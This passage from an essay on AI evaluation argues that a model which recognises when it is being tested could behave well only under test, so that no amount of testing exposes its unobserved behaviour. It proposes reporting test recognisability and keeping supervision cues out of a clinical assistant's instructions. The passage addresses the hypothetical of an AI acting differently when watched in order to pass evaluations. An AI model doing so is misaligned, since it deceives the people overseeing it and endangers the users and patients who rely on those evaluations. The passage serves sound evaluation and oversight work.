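The feature can be something that doesn't reveal a test, such as snow. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car rarely encounters snow in testing and then goes to someone who lives where it snows constantly. Evaluators can solve this by testing in snow. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random tests include the feature, about $3/\varepsilon$ tests give a 95% chance of including it at least once. But if the feature is the model's judgment that it is not being tested, and the model correctly identifies every test, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of tests will include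 the feature. The evaluator would have to examine the model's internal workings or watch it in real use.

This is a worst case and doesn't show that any particular model behaves this way, but it does mean that a developer should report how many of its tests the model could have recognised as tests, as well as how many the model passed. Similarly, in a supervised trial at the hospital, if the assistant's instructions mention that a clinician will check every entry, the assistant can tell the trial from the unsupervised work that follows. The developer should leave out any mention of the checking from the start, so that the instructions stay the same when the checking stops.
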